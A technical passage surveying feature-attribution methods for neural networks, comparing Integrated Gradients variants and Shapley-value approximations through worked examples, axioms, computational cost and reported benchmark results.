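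Scientific data often lack a neutral state. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies IG to the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of chaotic flow with three variables. With the average state as the baseline, all three variables had little importance near the center of the system's range, where there is little difference from the baseline to explain. According to the paper, an average state may never occur in a system with many variables, and a network's response to it may be misleading. For weather and climate, it suggests alternatives such as the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another run of the same simulation.

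For text, the usual baseline is a zero embedding, which differs from the embedding of every real word, so no word automatically gets zero attribution. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase of the sentence as another possible baseline. If the paraphrase of "the film was dreadful" is "the film was poor", the first three words match their baselines and get zero attribution, at least when the network takes plain word embeddings as its input. "Dreadful" gets the entire difference between the two scores, even if both sentences are clearly negative and the difference is tiny. A paraphrase therefore helps explain the effect of word choice, while a zero embedding is better suited to explaining why the network classified the sentence as negative at all.

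## Unrealistic inputs and the choice of path

Baseline Shapley and marginal Shapley both run the network on mixtures that take some features from the input $x$ and the rest from a baseline or another row of data. Many of these mixtures could never occur. Nothing in training makes the network produce sensible outputs for them, yet the attributions depend on those outputs.

Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset with features $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an engineered third feature, $X_3 = X_1X_2$. Take the input $(2,3,6)$ and the baseline $(0,0,0)$. Of the six hybrid inputs between them, only $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$ satisfy the equation. The other four, such as $(2,3,0)$, are impossible. Marginal Shapley has the same problem, because it combines the 2 and the 3 with a value of $X_3$ from another row.

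With a black baseline, each hybrid image keeps part of the photograph and replaces the rest with black, producing images that ordinary training sets don't contain. When the players are single pixels, a typical coalition of half the pixels looks like a photograph under heavy static, and when they are larger regions, the photograph has black patches.

Sundararajan and colleagues had no measurements when they raised this objection in 2017, and wrote only that they "speculate that this could lead to attribution artifacts". Later work supports the concern by showing that a model's behavior on such inputs can make marginal Shapley explanations misleading.

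### Shapley values restricted to realistic inputs

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) compares marginal Shapley with conditional Shapley, which fills in absent features only with values that fit the present ones. It calls the first "off-manifold" and the second "on-manifold". The manifold is the thin, curved region that realistic inputs occupy within the space of all possible inputs.

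Looking up matching rows is hopeless for images, so Frye and colleagues propose two ways to learn the conditional averages instead.

The first uses a generative model to fill in the absent features. An encoder network compresses complete inputs into short codes, and a decoder turns codes back into inputs. A second encoder is trained to predict a distribution over codes from the present features alone. To estimate $v(S)$, one samples codes from this distribution, decodes them and averages the output of the network being explained over the decoded inputs.

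The second trains a separate network $g$ to predict $f(x)$ when a special value, such as $-1$, marks the absent features. Training minimizes the average of

$$\bigl(f(x) - g(x_S)\bigr)^2$$

over random inputs and coalitions. The best guess under squared error is the mean, so $g$ approaches the average of $f$ over inputs that agree with $x$ on $S$, which is exactly the conditional rule. This approach needs a new $g$ for every model, but it was more accurate, and it reached the same precision with about a tenth as many model evaluations.

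On a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the squared error was 0.045 for the marginal rule, 0.026 for the generative model and 0.012 for the separate network. The marginal rule could not have had the lowest error, because the conditional average minimizes this error by definition. The sizes of the coalitions are more informative. Under the marginal rule, most of the attribution came from coalitions that contained nearly all the pixels, because the network could make sensible predictions only when few pixels were missing. Under the conditional rule, it needed far fewer pixels to do so. The conditional attributions also traced the pen strokes more clearly.

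Another of their networks predicted whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, was older than the median age. Most of its eight inputs were weights and lengths, which are tightly correlated. Frye and colleagues averaged the Shapley values for the correct label over the data, so that each feature's total was its share of the network's accuracy. One feature had a large negative total under the marginal rule, while the conditional totals were all positive. The negative total was calculated correctly, but it describes accuracy on unrealistic inputs that mix measurements from different abalones.

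The clearest errors involved a tree-based outlier detector, not a network. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the outliers, the first five features were close to one value and the remaining 15 were close to the other, so a correct explanation should give the first five the largest attributions. Marginal Shapley failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley failed much less often. The marginal rule has this problem because mixing a row of zeros with a row of ones produces an outlier, so it averages over many outliers even when it is supposed to represent normal data.

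However, conditional values can't reveal which features a network uses, as the redlining example showed. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches a perfect predictor of the label $y$, the conditional value function approaches $p(y \mid x_S)$. This is the probability of the label given the present features, and it doesn't depend on the model.

They checked this with 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of ten features in a survey of drug use. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched the conditional Shapley values of a single forest that used all ten. This makes the values useful for studying the data but harder to interpret when studying the network, because the clearer pen strokes may partly show which pixels distinguish one digit from another, whether or not this network relies on them.

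### Is the straight line more realistic?

IG changes all the pixels together instead of mixing pixels from two images. With a black baseline, every point on its path is the same photograph at a lower brightness, and dim photographs exist. The straight line also preserves linear, but not nonlinear, relationships that hold at both ends, whereas the hybrids can break even the linear ones.

For example, the input halfway from $(0,0,0)$ to $(2,3,6)$ is $(1, 1.5, 3)$, although $1 \times 1.5 = 1.5$. Every point strictly between the ends violates $X_3 = X_1X_2$. The violation is at most 1.5, compared with 6 for each impossible hybrid, so the straight line is closer to the data here than those hybrids are.

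Path methods assume that the images along the path lie between a feature's absence and its presence. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, also question whether the paths in use meet this condition. For instance, a classifier may treat a gray shirt at half brightness as a black shirt, which is a different feature rather than a weaker version of the same one.

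IG can also depend heavily on how the function behaves far from the input. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* gives the example of a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, the first feature has three times the slope of the second. But with a baseline of zero, IG gives the first feature 2.5 and the second 3.5, because two-thirds of the path lies where both features are at most 1. The paper proposes starting instead from training images that the network treats similarly to the input, which keeps the path short. The attribution then explains how the output differs from the output for those images, not from the output at zero. The zero-baseline attribution is correct as an explanation of how the output rose from 0 to 6, since 4 of those 6 units arose where both features are at most 1.

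In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) isolated the effect using a function of two features with a single bump. They moved the bump in a circle around the baseline, keeping it far from the input. IG's attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the input. Murphy and Shrestha call such effects "shadows".

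### Where the speckles come from

IG attributions for photographs often look speckled, with credit scattered over the background. *Guided Integrated Gradients* attributes part of this to the gradients along the straight line. For one photograph, the output hardly changed after the first 30% of the path, but the gradient stayed large. Overall, the gradient was more than ten times as large as the rate at which the output changed along the path.

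The two are compatible because each pixel's contribution at a given step is its slope times its movement, and only the sum of these products has to match the change in the output. Large positive and negative contributions can cancel across pixels while leaving each pixel with a sizable attribution. The gradients at different steps were correlated, so the same pixels' contributions kept adding up. If the gradients had varied randomly from step to step, each pixel's contributions would also have tended to cancel.

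Calling this noise assumes that those pixels don't matter to the network. That is plausible for a patch of sky behind a bird, but the network may be sensitive to the sky, in which case a faithful attribution would look speckled. A cleaner picture alone is therefore weak evidence of a better explanation, and alternatives to the straight-line path have to pass other tests.

### Sharpening a blurred image

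Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, introduced Blur IG, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and gradually sharpens it. If $L(\alpha)$ is the input after a Gaussian blur of scale $\alpha$, which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, the attribution to pixel $i$ is

$$\int_{\alpha_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(L(\alpha)\bigr)\,\frac{dL_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

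The argument for a blurring path is that a perturbation should only destroy information. If it adds something, the network may respond to the addition, and the attribution will highlight a feature that the input doesn't have. More blurring should therefore never make a bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker. Among symmetric blurs that treat all scales alike, only the Gaussian has this property. Fading toward black makes dark spots darker, and fading toward random noise can create new spots.

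One test of whether Blur IG's path is more natural than IG's used 50 correctly classified images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. For each image, it recorded the last wrong label the network produced along the path before settling on the right one. For lemons, the most common was "ping-pong ball" with Blur IG and "jackfruit" with IG. The average distance between the wrong and right labels in WordNet, a tree of related concepts, was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random-noise baseline, a small but real difference.

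They also scored how well each attribution separated pixels inside a human-drawn box around the object from pixels outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 9,684 ImageNet images, Blur IG scored 0.738, compared with 0.710 for IG with a black baseline and 0.729 for IG averaged over black and white baselines. The scores were nearly equal on retina scans.

Unlike IG, Blur IG can also show the level of detail at which a network recognizes something. Most of the attribution for a steel arch bridge accumulated while the image was still quite blurred, and most of the attribution for a Maltese dog accumulated near the end, when fine detail appeared.

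The most blurred image serves as the baseline in Blur IG, and someone has to choose how blurred it should be, although Xu and colleagues say the method needs no baseline. Completeness holds relative to that image. Blur IG also satisfies linearity and dummy, because its path depends on the image and not on the network. It violates symmetry, because two interchangeable pixels of equal brightness can have different neighbors and so change differently as the image is blurred. Xu and colleagues argue that symmetry is a poor fit for images because it ignores where the pixels are.

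The path can violate two other axioms. Affine scale invariance fails because rescaling a single pixel changes the blur around it, although this hardly matters when all pixels share a unit. Non-decreasing positivity, which rules out looping paths, fails because a pixel's value can reverse direction along the path. For example, a black dot on a white plate may start out gray, brighten as the plate takes shape and darken again as the dot appears.

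### Letting the gradients choose the order

Guided IG chooses its path one step at a time until the image is complete. At each step, it computes the gradient and moves only some of the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, the 10% with the smallest slopes. It delays pixels with steep slopes because their slopes may fall before they move.

Guided IG brings back the mixtures that IG avoids. Partway along its path, some pixels have their final values and others are still black, much as in a single ordering from the Shapley calculation. The path can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the straight line. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) warn in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* that the path may stray into regions of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a network to make mistakes. To keep the path closer to the straight line, Guided IG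 can use anchors, which are points on that line that the path must pass through.

The anchors turned out to matter. Using the same kind of score as Xu and colleagues, the Guided IG experiments gave these results with a black baseline:

| Method | ImageNet (Inception network) | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
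| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, Guided IG performed best on photographs but did worse on retina scans than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. There were only 165 scans, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

Another test added up each pixel's attributions around a closed path, from an image A through two random intermediate points, B and C, and back to A. The experimenters argued that the correct total for every pixel is zero, since every closed path has a reverse that cancels it. Across 10,000 such paths, Guided IG's squared error was between a fifth and a little over a quarter of IG's, depending on the network. The test favors Guided IG somewhat, because a method designed to produce small attributions will also tend to have small errors in absolute terms.

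### Paths through realistic images

A more direct response to the objection is to keep the whole path among realistic images. Zaher and colleagues do this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks like the encoder and decoder that Frye and colleagues used. Manifold IG encodes the baseline and the input as two codes, then looks for a route $z(t)$ between them that minimizes

$$\int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{d}{dt}\, g\bigl(z(t)\bigr) \right\rVert dt,$$

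where $g$ is the decoder. This is the total distance that the decoded image travels, so the method finds the shortest route that stays on the manifold. It then adds up the classifier's gradients along the decoded images.

Zaher and colleagues report attributions that are less speckled and harder to manipulate with small changes to the image. But they trained the classifier on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary classifier. The path also ends at a reconstruction of the input, and the attributions add up to the change in output between two reconstructions. Completeness holds for the original images only if the autoencoder reproduces them exactly. The method satisfies linearity because the classifier doesn't affect the path, but it doesn't satisfy symmetry because interchangeable pixels need not move together.

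*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* independently compared several path methods, with less encouraging results. It used the DiffID score, on which higher is better. The scores for three networks on ImageNet were as follows.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Enhanced IG (straight line between codes) | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
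| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The two methods that aim for realistic images scored almost the same as plain IG. If unrealistic inputs were the main cause of IG's poor scores, these methods should have gained the most. Other factors may explain why they did not. All of the methods except Blur IG started from a black image, which is unrealistic, and an autoencoder may not capture ImageNet photographs well. DiffID also runs the network on unrealistic images, because it inserts and removes pixels. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that realism alone improves a path.

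### Coarse structure first

Spectral IG, the method with the highest scores in the table, adds large-scale structure before detail. It treats the difference $x - x'$ in each color channel as a grid of numbers and uses singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and has a strength $\sigma_i$, with $\sigma_1$ the largest. Spectral IG adds the patterns from strongest to weakest, so each stage is the closest approximation to the full difference possible with that many patterns.

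To avoid sudden jumps, each pattern fades in over a stretch of the path. It starts at

$$s_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

and is fully present at $s_i + \omega$. With the paper's setting of $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest pattern enters between 0 and 0.4, one half as strong enters between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest enter between about 0.6 and 1. Setting $\omega = 1$ makes all patterns enter together, which gives IG.

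Beyond ImageNet, Spectral IG also had the best score in four of six comparisons on photographs of pets and flowers. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the experimenters removed the top-ranked half of the pixels from every image and retrained the network from scratch, which makes the test less dependent on how a network responds to strange inputs. Accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than with any other method they tried. In a pilot study on text, however, Spectral IG approached IG's performance only when the patterns were added at nearly the same time, so the order seems to help mainly with images.

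According to the paper, the approximation theorem justifies the order of the patterns but does not prove that the attributions are faithful. The intermediate images can also be strange. For a $2 \times 2$ image with one black pixel and three white pixels of brightness 1, the path from a black baseline brightens the black pixel to about 0.41 before returning it to 0. Along the way, the diagonally opposite pixel rises to about 1.16, brighter than white.

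The advantage of this detour is that a black pixel can receive credit even with a black baseline, which is impossible under IG. But the path is not monotone, so Spectral IG, like Blur IG, can violate non-decreasing positivity. Spectral IG keeps completeness, dummy and linearity. The paper proves a form of symmetry only for quarter turns and reflections of the whole image. If these never change the network's output, then rotating or reflecting an image does the same to its attribution map. Two interchangeable pixels can still receive different attributions.

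### Paths through distributions

Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, replaces each point on the path with a distribution of inputs in which every pixel is normally distributed. The pixel values are standardized, so the path starts at random noise, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every pixel. It ends with each mean at the pixel's actual value and each spread at 0.25. At each of 50 steps, the method draws 10 noisy images and estimates how the network's average output responds to changes in each pixel's mean and spread. A pixel's attribution is the sum of both effects over the path.

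The averaging reduces the influence of any one strange input. In the test with the moving bump, Reveal-IG's attributions still changed when the bump crossed the path, but less than IG's did. Over 100 images, IG, Guided IG and Blur IG accumulated most of their attribution early, while the path was still far from the input, whereas Reveal-IG accumulated most of its attribution late.

Murphy and Shrestha used 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 to measure how much more the output responded to inserting the top-ranked pixels than to deleting them. When they ranked pixels by positive attribution only, Reveal-IG scored 0.234, Guided IG 0.104, Blur IG 0.085 and IG 0.076. When they ignored the signs, Blur IG scored 0.199 and Reveal-IG 0.196. Reveal-IG's advantage therefore comes mainly from distinguishing evidence for a label from evidence against it.

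Reveal-IG's inputs are still unrealistic. It draws each pixel independently, so its early images are pure static. For tabular data, it samples each feature independently from the training data, which produces the same impossible combinations as marginal Shapley. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP, a common way to approximate marginal Shapley values, did better than both Reveal-IG and IG at predicting which features would raise or lower the output. But the test works by replacing features, which favors methods that do the same.

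Reveal-IG's attributions add up to the difference between the average output for slightly noisy copies of the input and the average output for static, so it satisfies completeness only for these averages. The version with a fixed final spread keeps linearity, dummy and symmetry. Another version picks the final spread for each image by checking how much noise the network tolerates, which makes the path depend on the network.

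### The price of a path that depends on the network

Guided IG's path depends on the network throughout, so the method can violate linearity. For example, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the two slopes of $x_1x_2$ are equal at the start, so Guided IG moves both features together and gives each 1/2. For $2x_1$, it gives 2 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Linearity would therefore require $(2.5,\ 0.5)$ for the sum, $x_1x_2 + 2x_1$. But the first feature now has the steeper slope, so Guided IG moves the second feature first, while its slope is 0, and the attribution is $(3, 0)$. Adding a term that involves only the first feature has reduced the second feature's attribution from 1/2 to 0.

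This makes it harder to compare labels. To explain why a network preferred "cat" to "dog", one can subtract IG's attributions for the "dog" score from those for the "cat" score. With Guided IG, this subtraction generally gives a different result from attributing the difference between the scores directly, and it is unclear which result to believe.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* leaves additivity for further study but observes that in practice people explain one given function. Additivity across networks may matter little to a user who is explaining a single score from a single network, and the axiom also has critics.

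A more serious cost is that linearity does much of the work in limiting which attributions are possible. For $x_1x_2$, monotone paths allow every split from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. If the path may depend on the network, the remaining axioms do little to prevent a different choice for every function, so the rule for choosing the path needs its own justification. Guided IG's rule is an attempt to minimize

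$$\sum_{i}\int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\right|dt,$$

which penalizes positive and negative contributions that cancel. That makes sense if cancellation is noise. If the network really weighs evidence for and against a label, the rule may understate the conflict.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) takes a similar approach to Guided IG. It treats distances as longer where gradients are large and looks for a short path around those regions. Paths that do not depend on the model can still pass through them, which the paper criticizes, but avoiding them has not proved necessary for good scores. Spectral IG, whose path does not depend on the network, beat Guided IG in all nine of the DiffID comparisons (three networks and three sets of photographs), and Blur IG beat Guided IG in eight. So far, the largest reported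 gains on images have not required giving up linearity.

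## The cost of computing attributions for large networks

The Shapley formula sums over every coalition of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. A loan application with 20 entries has about a million. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and $2^{10{,}000}$ coalitions, a number with 3,011 digits. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection when they proposed IG, for which they found 20 to 300 gradient calls enough. Evaluating even a single ordering of the pixels for Shapley values takes about 10,000 calls to the network, one for each pixel added.

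IG's computing time hardly depends on the number of features, because one gradient calculation gives the slopes for all the pixels at once. A gradient call takes a few times as long as an ordinary call, but 300 of them still take much less time than evaluating one ordering of 10,000 pixels.

An exact algorithm is unlikely to compute Shapley values efficiently for every network. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, note that computing them exactly is #P-hard, which puts the task among counting problems that computer scientists consider even harder than NP-hard ones. This result concerns the worst case, so good approximations, and exact answers for particular networks, may still be possible.

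### Sampling orderings

The simplest approximation draws random orderings and averages each feature's contribution over them. The estimates are right on average, and their typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of orderings. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2, but each ordering gives it either 0 or 1, so one draw is off by 1/2. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes 2,500 orderings. If the 100 by 100 image needed the same number, at 10,000 calls per ordering, it would take 25 million calls.

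In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) sampled orderings of the pixels for 50 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, until the Shapley values settled. This took four hours and about 6 million evaluations of a small network.

To detect a poor estimate, users have to repeat the sampling and see how much the attributions vary. Checking completeness doesn't help, because the attributions satisfy it even after a single sampled ordering.

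### Fitting a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced as part of SHAP, looks for one number per feature such that the numbers for the features in a coalition add up to roughly what that coalition earns. It minimizes

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

over all coalitions except the empty and full ones, while requiring the $\phi_i$ to satisfy completeness. With these weights and every coalition included, the solution is exactly the Shapley value.

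For example, consider $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(3,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Changing only feature 1 from its baseline raises the output by 3, changing only feature 2 raises it by 1, and changing both raises it by 3. No pair of attributions can match all three increases, since 3 and 1 don't add up to 3. The least-squares fit that keeps their sum at 3 subtracts 0.5 from each, which gives the Baseline Shapley values, 2.5 and 0.5.

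In practice KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Even with sampling, a regression with 10,000 unknowns needs at least about 10,000 coalitions, and usually many more.

Newer estimators are more accurate for the same number of calls. Reversing an ordering of the features swaps those that come before feature $i$ with those that come after it. Any part of $v$ that is the same for a coalition and its complement cancels between the two orderings, so Shapley values depend only on the differences $v(S) - v(\bar S)$. The regression method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits only the remaining part of $v$.

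Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, combine the same idea with a statistical model that uses the results so far to choose the next pair of coalitions to evaluate. They tested the method on 15 problems with 13 to 111 features. On average, it matched the accuracy of the regression method above with as little as half as many evaluations. Choosing the pairs takes time, so the regression method reached a given accuracy sooner when each evaluation took a hundredth of a second. When each took a tenth of a second or more, the adaptive method had the lowest average error for the same total time. On the larger problems, choosing 8,192 coalitions took about 15 minutes, not counting the time to evaluate them.

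### Grouping pixels or words

The image and text networks in those tests had only 14 or 16 features, because each feature was a region of the image or a piece of the text. Grouping inputs this way is the most effective way to reduce the computation. Sixteen regions give 65,536 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all against one baseline. Marginal Shapley values require averaging over background data, and with 100 rows this takes about 6.5 million network evaluations, which makes sampling attractive again.

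For text, the natural player is a word or token, whose embedding may contain hundreds of numbers that all switch on together. Images have no such obvious units, and the choice of regions affects the result. For example, if the function is $x_1x_2x_3$, the baseline is $(0,0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1,1)$, each feature gets 1/3, so the first two get 2/3 in total. If those two are grouped into one player, the group gets only 1/2, because there are now two players. The value of an image region can therefore differ from the sum of the values its pixels would get individually.

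IG doesn't have this problem. Adding up the attributions of a region's pixels gives the same number as treating the region as a single feature that moves from its baseline to its actual value.

### Working through the layers

Other approximations use the structure of the network. Ancona and colleagues call theirs Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). It starts from the fact that every coalition size has the same total weight in the Shapley formula, so

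$$\phi_i = \frac1n \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \bigl(\text{average contribution of } i \text{ to coalitions of size } k\bigr).$$

DASP estimates each of these averages by treating the coalition as random. A hidden unit in the first layer adds up the weighted values of whichever features are present. When there are many features, this sum is roughly normally distributed, and short formulas give its mean and variance. DASP passes the means and variances forward through the layers, once with feature $i$ and once without it, and takes the difference between the two average outputs.

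The variance matters because of ReLU. If a unit's input averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its output averages about 0.4, even though ReLU maps 0 to 0.

DASP needs on the order of $n^2$ evaluations instead of $2^n$, or $Kn$ if it uses only $K$ of the coalition sizes. For 10,000 pixels and ten sizes, that is still about 100,000 evaluations. In tests on handwritten digits, DNA sequences and medical data, Ancona and colleagues found that DASP came closer to the Shapley values than faster methods did, and that sampling needed many more evaluations to match its accuracy. DASP keeps some error however long it runs, because it treats the units in a layer as independent. It came closer than IG, but this doesn't count against IG, which computes a different quantity.

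DeepSHAP is much faster. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) describes how DeepSHAP replaces each nonlinear component with a straight line and passes multipliers back through the layers in a single backward pass. If a ReLU receives $-1$ for the baseline and 3 for the actual input, its input rises by 4 and its output rises by 3, so the multiplier is 3/4. DeepSHAP combines the multipliers from successive layers as if they were derivatives, but the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values in general.

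Sundararajan and Najmi show the consequence with $x_1x_2x_3$, again with every feature going from 0 to 1. If the network first computes $x_1x_2$ and then multiplies by $x_3$, the last step splits the credit equally between $x_3$ and the product $x_1x_2$. The earlier step then splits the product's half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which gives $(1/4, 1/4, 1/2)$. If the network starts with $x_2x_3$ instead, the result is $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$. Baseline Shapley and IG both give each feature 1/3 in either case.

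The same thing happens in networks made only of ReLUs and sums. Sundararajan and colleagues give two that always have equal outputs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(3,1)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier rule gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for the first network and $(2, -1)$ for the second. Baseline Shapley and IG give $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both. Each pair sums to 1, so checking completeness again does not reveal the problem.

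DeepSHAP reduces computation by giving up implementation invariance, the axiom that networks that compute the same function should have the same attributions. Someone who chose Shapley values for their axioms has little reason to accept this tradeoff.

### Training a network to produce the values

If users want explanations for many inputs to one network, they can pay most of the cost in advance. FastSHAP trains a second network $\Phi$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a full list of attributions. Training draws random inputs and coalitions and reduces the average of

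$$\Bigl[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\Phi_i(x)\Bigr]^2.$$

This is KernelSHAP's regression, solved for all inputs together instead of one at a time. A final adjustment makes the attributions satisfy completeness. Later work used a vision transformer, a type of image network, as the second network.

*OperatorSHAP* extends the approach to networks that predict physical systems from measurements on a grid, and allows the grid to change between inputs. The table gives errors for a network that models the Burgers equation, a simple equation of fluid motion. The errors are relative to Shapley values estimated with 300,000 calls, and an attribution of all zeros would have an error of 1.

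| Grid points | KernelSHAP | IG, 50 steps | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.100 |
| 256 | 0.317 | 0.094 | 0.195 |
| 1,024 | 28.1 | 0.317 | 0.480 |

KernelSHAP used 1,024 model calls for the two smaller grids and 2,048 for the largest. Two calls per feature were far too few, and its estimates were much worse than assigning every feature an attribution of zero would have been.

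IG has the lowest error in every row, although it isn't designed to estimate Shapley values, because this problem is nearly additive and IG matches Shapley values on additive functions. But on a model of shallow water with 64 grid points, IG's error was 0.731 and OperatorSHAP's was 0.093. IG also fails when the output is a yes-or-no decision, because the slope of a threshold is zero almost everywhere, so every feature gets an attribution of zero. OperatorSHAP can explain such outputs because it only requires running the network forward.

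Once trained, OperatorSHAP was orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP. Its advantage over IG was modest. Where IG could match its accuracy in predicting the outputs for random coalitions, IG took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long. With training included, OperatorSHAP took less time than the sampling and regression methods only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem. It therefore suits a company that attaches an explanation to every prediction. A researcher examining a few hundred images, or one who keeps changing the network, would spend more time on training than the faster explanations saved.

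### Checking against exact values

Most users of SHAP never see the exact values that it approximates. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the output of the public SHAP software with exact values for six small classifiers with 6 to 10 binary features. SHAP's values never matched the exact ones. The software ranked the features correctly for only 113 of 3,200 inputs (3.53%), and it misordered more than four pairs of features for about 70% of the inputs.

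This is a poor result for problems with at most 1,024 coalitions, but the ranking test is harsh. A tiny error is enough to swap two features whose exact values are almost equal. The results also varied widely between classifiers. One had the right order for 50 of its 64 inputs, and four never had it. These classifiers were logical circuits derived from decision trees, so the percentages don't carry over to neural networks. (Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that exact Shapley values mislead, which is a separate question.)

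Boetius and colleagues make similar checks possible for neural networks. Their method sorts coalitions into groups and calculates the lowest and highest contribution a feature could make to any coalition in each group. Multiplying each group's bounds by its total weight and summing the results gives bounds on the Shapley value, which tighten as the method splits the groups further.

We can bound the Shapley value of feature 3 in $x_1x_2x_3$ by splitting the coalitions according to whether they contain feature 1. Those without it have a total weight of 1/2, and feature 3 adds nothing to any of them. Those with it also have a total weight of 1/2, and feature 3 adds between 0 and 1 to each, so its Shapley value is between 0 and 1/2. Splitting the second group by feature 2 gives the exact value of 1/3, because feature 3 adds 1 to the coalition with feature 2, which has weight 1/3, and 0 to the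 one without it, which has weight 1/6.

The method saves time on groups that need no further splitting. For one digit image divided into 64 regions, with more than $10^{19}$ coalitions, it found the exact values in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant across many of the coalitions. Tabular data were often harder. The largest tabular problem it solved exactly had 25 features and took about five minutes. With 60 features, it could bound the values only to within 10% of the output, and on three other datasets, all with fewer than 60 features, it found no tight bounds.

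For small problems, computing exact Shapley values can be faster than estimating them carefully. Boetius and colleagues found that the exact calculation took 25 seconds on a dataset about mushrooms. Running KernelSHAP 100 times to measure how much its estimates varied took 346 seconds at the largest sample size that fit in memory, and the estimates were still less accurate.

Another option is to restrict the model. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) gives exact algorithms for tensor networks, which represent a huge table of outputs as a product of small tables. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible inputs, but a tensor train, which links the small tables in a chain, might store all its outputs in 20 tables of at most 50 numbers each. The Shapley weights fit into a chain of the same kind, so multiplying the chains together replaces the sum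 over coalitions. With enough parallel processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

Marzouk and colleagues also apply this to binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all $-1$ or $+1$. Exact computation is feasible if the layers are narrow, but remains hard for wide networks even when they have only a few layers. Networks that recognize photographs usually have wide layers, so this result is of little use for them.

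### The numerical error of IG

IG is also an approximation in practice, because software replaces the integral with a sum over discrete steps. For $f = x^2$ with baseline 0 and input 1, the slope at point $t$ is $2t$. Averaging the slopes at the ends of $m$ equal steps gives an attribution of $(m+1)/m$ instead of 1, which is 5% too high with 20 steps and 0.3% too high with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually keep the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

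Steep jumps cause the worst errors. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 while $t$ goes from 0.501 to 0.504 and is flat elsewhere. With 100 equal steps, no evaluation point falls inside the rise and the attribution is 0. With 300 steps, one point does, and the attribution is 1.11.

By completeness, exact IG attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so a gap between their computed sum and this difference reveals numerical error. Sundararajan and colleagues advise increasing the number of steps until the gap is small. This check can miss errors that cancel. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, 20 steps give attributions of $1.05$ and $-1.05$, which add up to the correct total of 0 even though each is 5% too large in magnitude.

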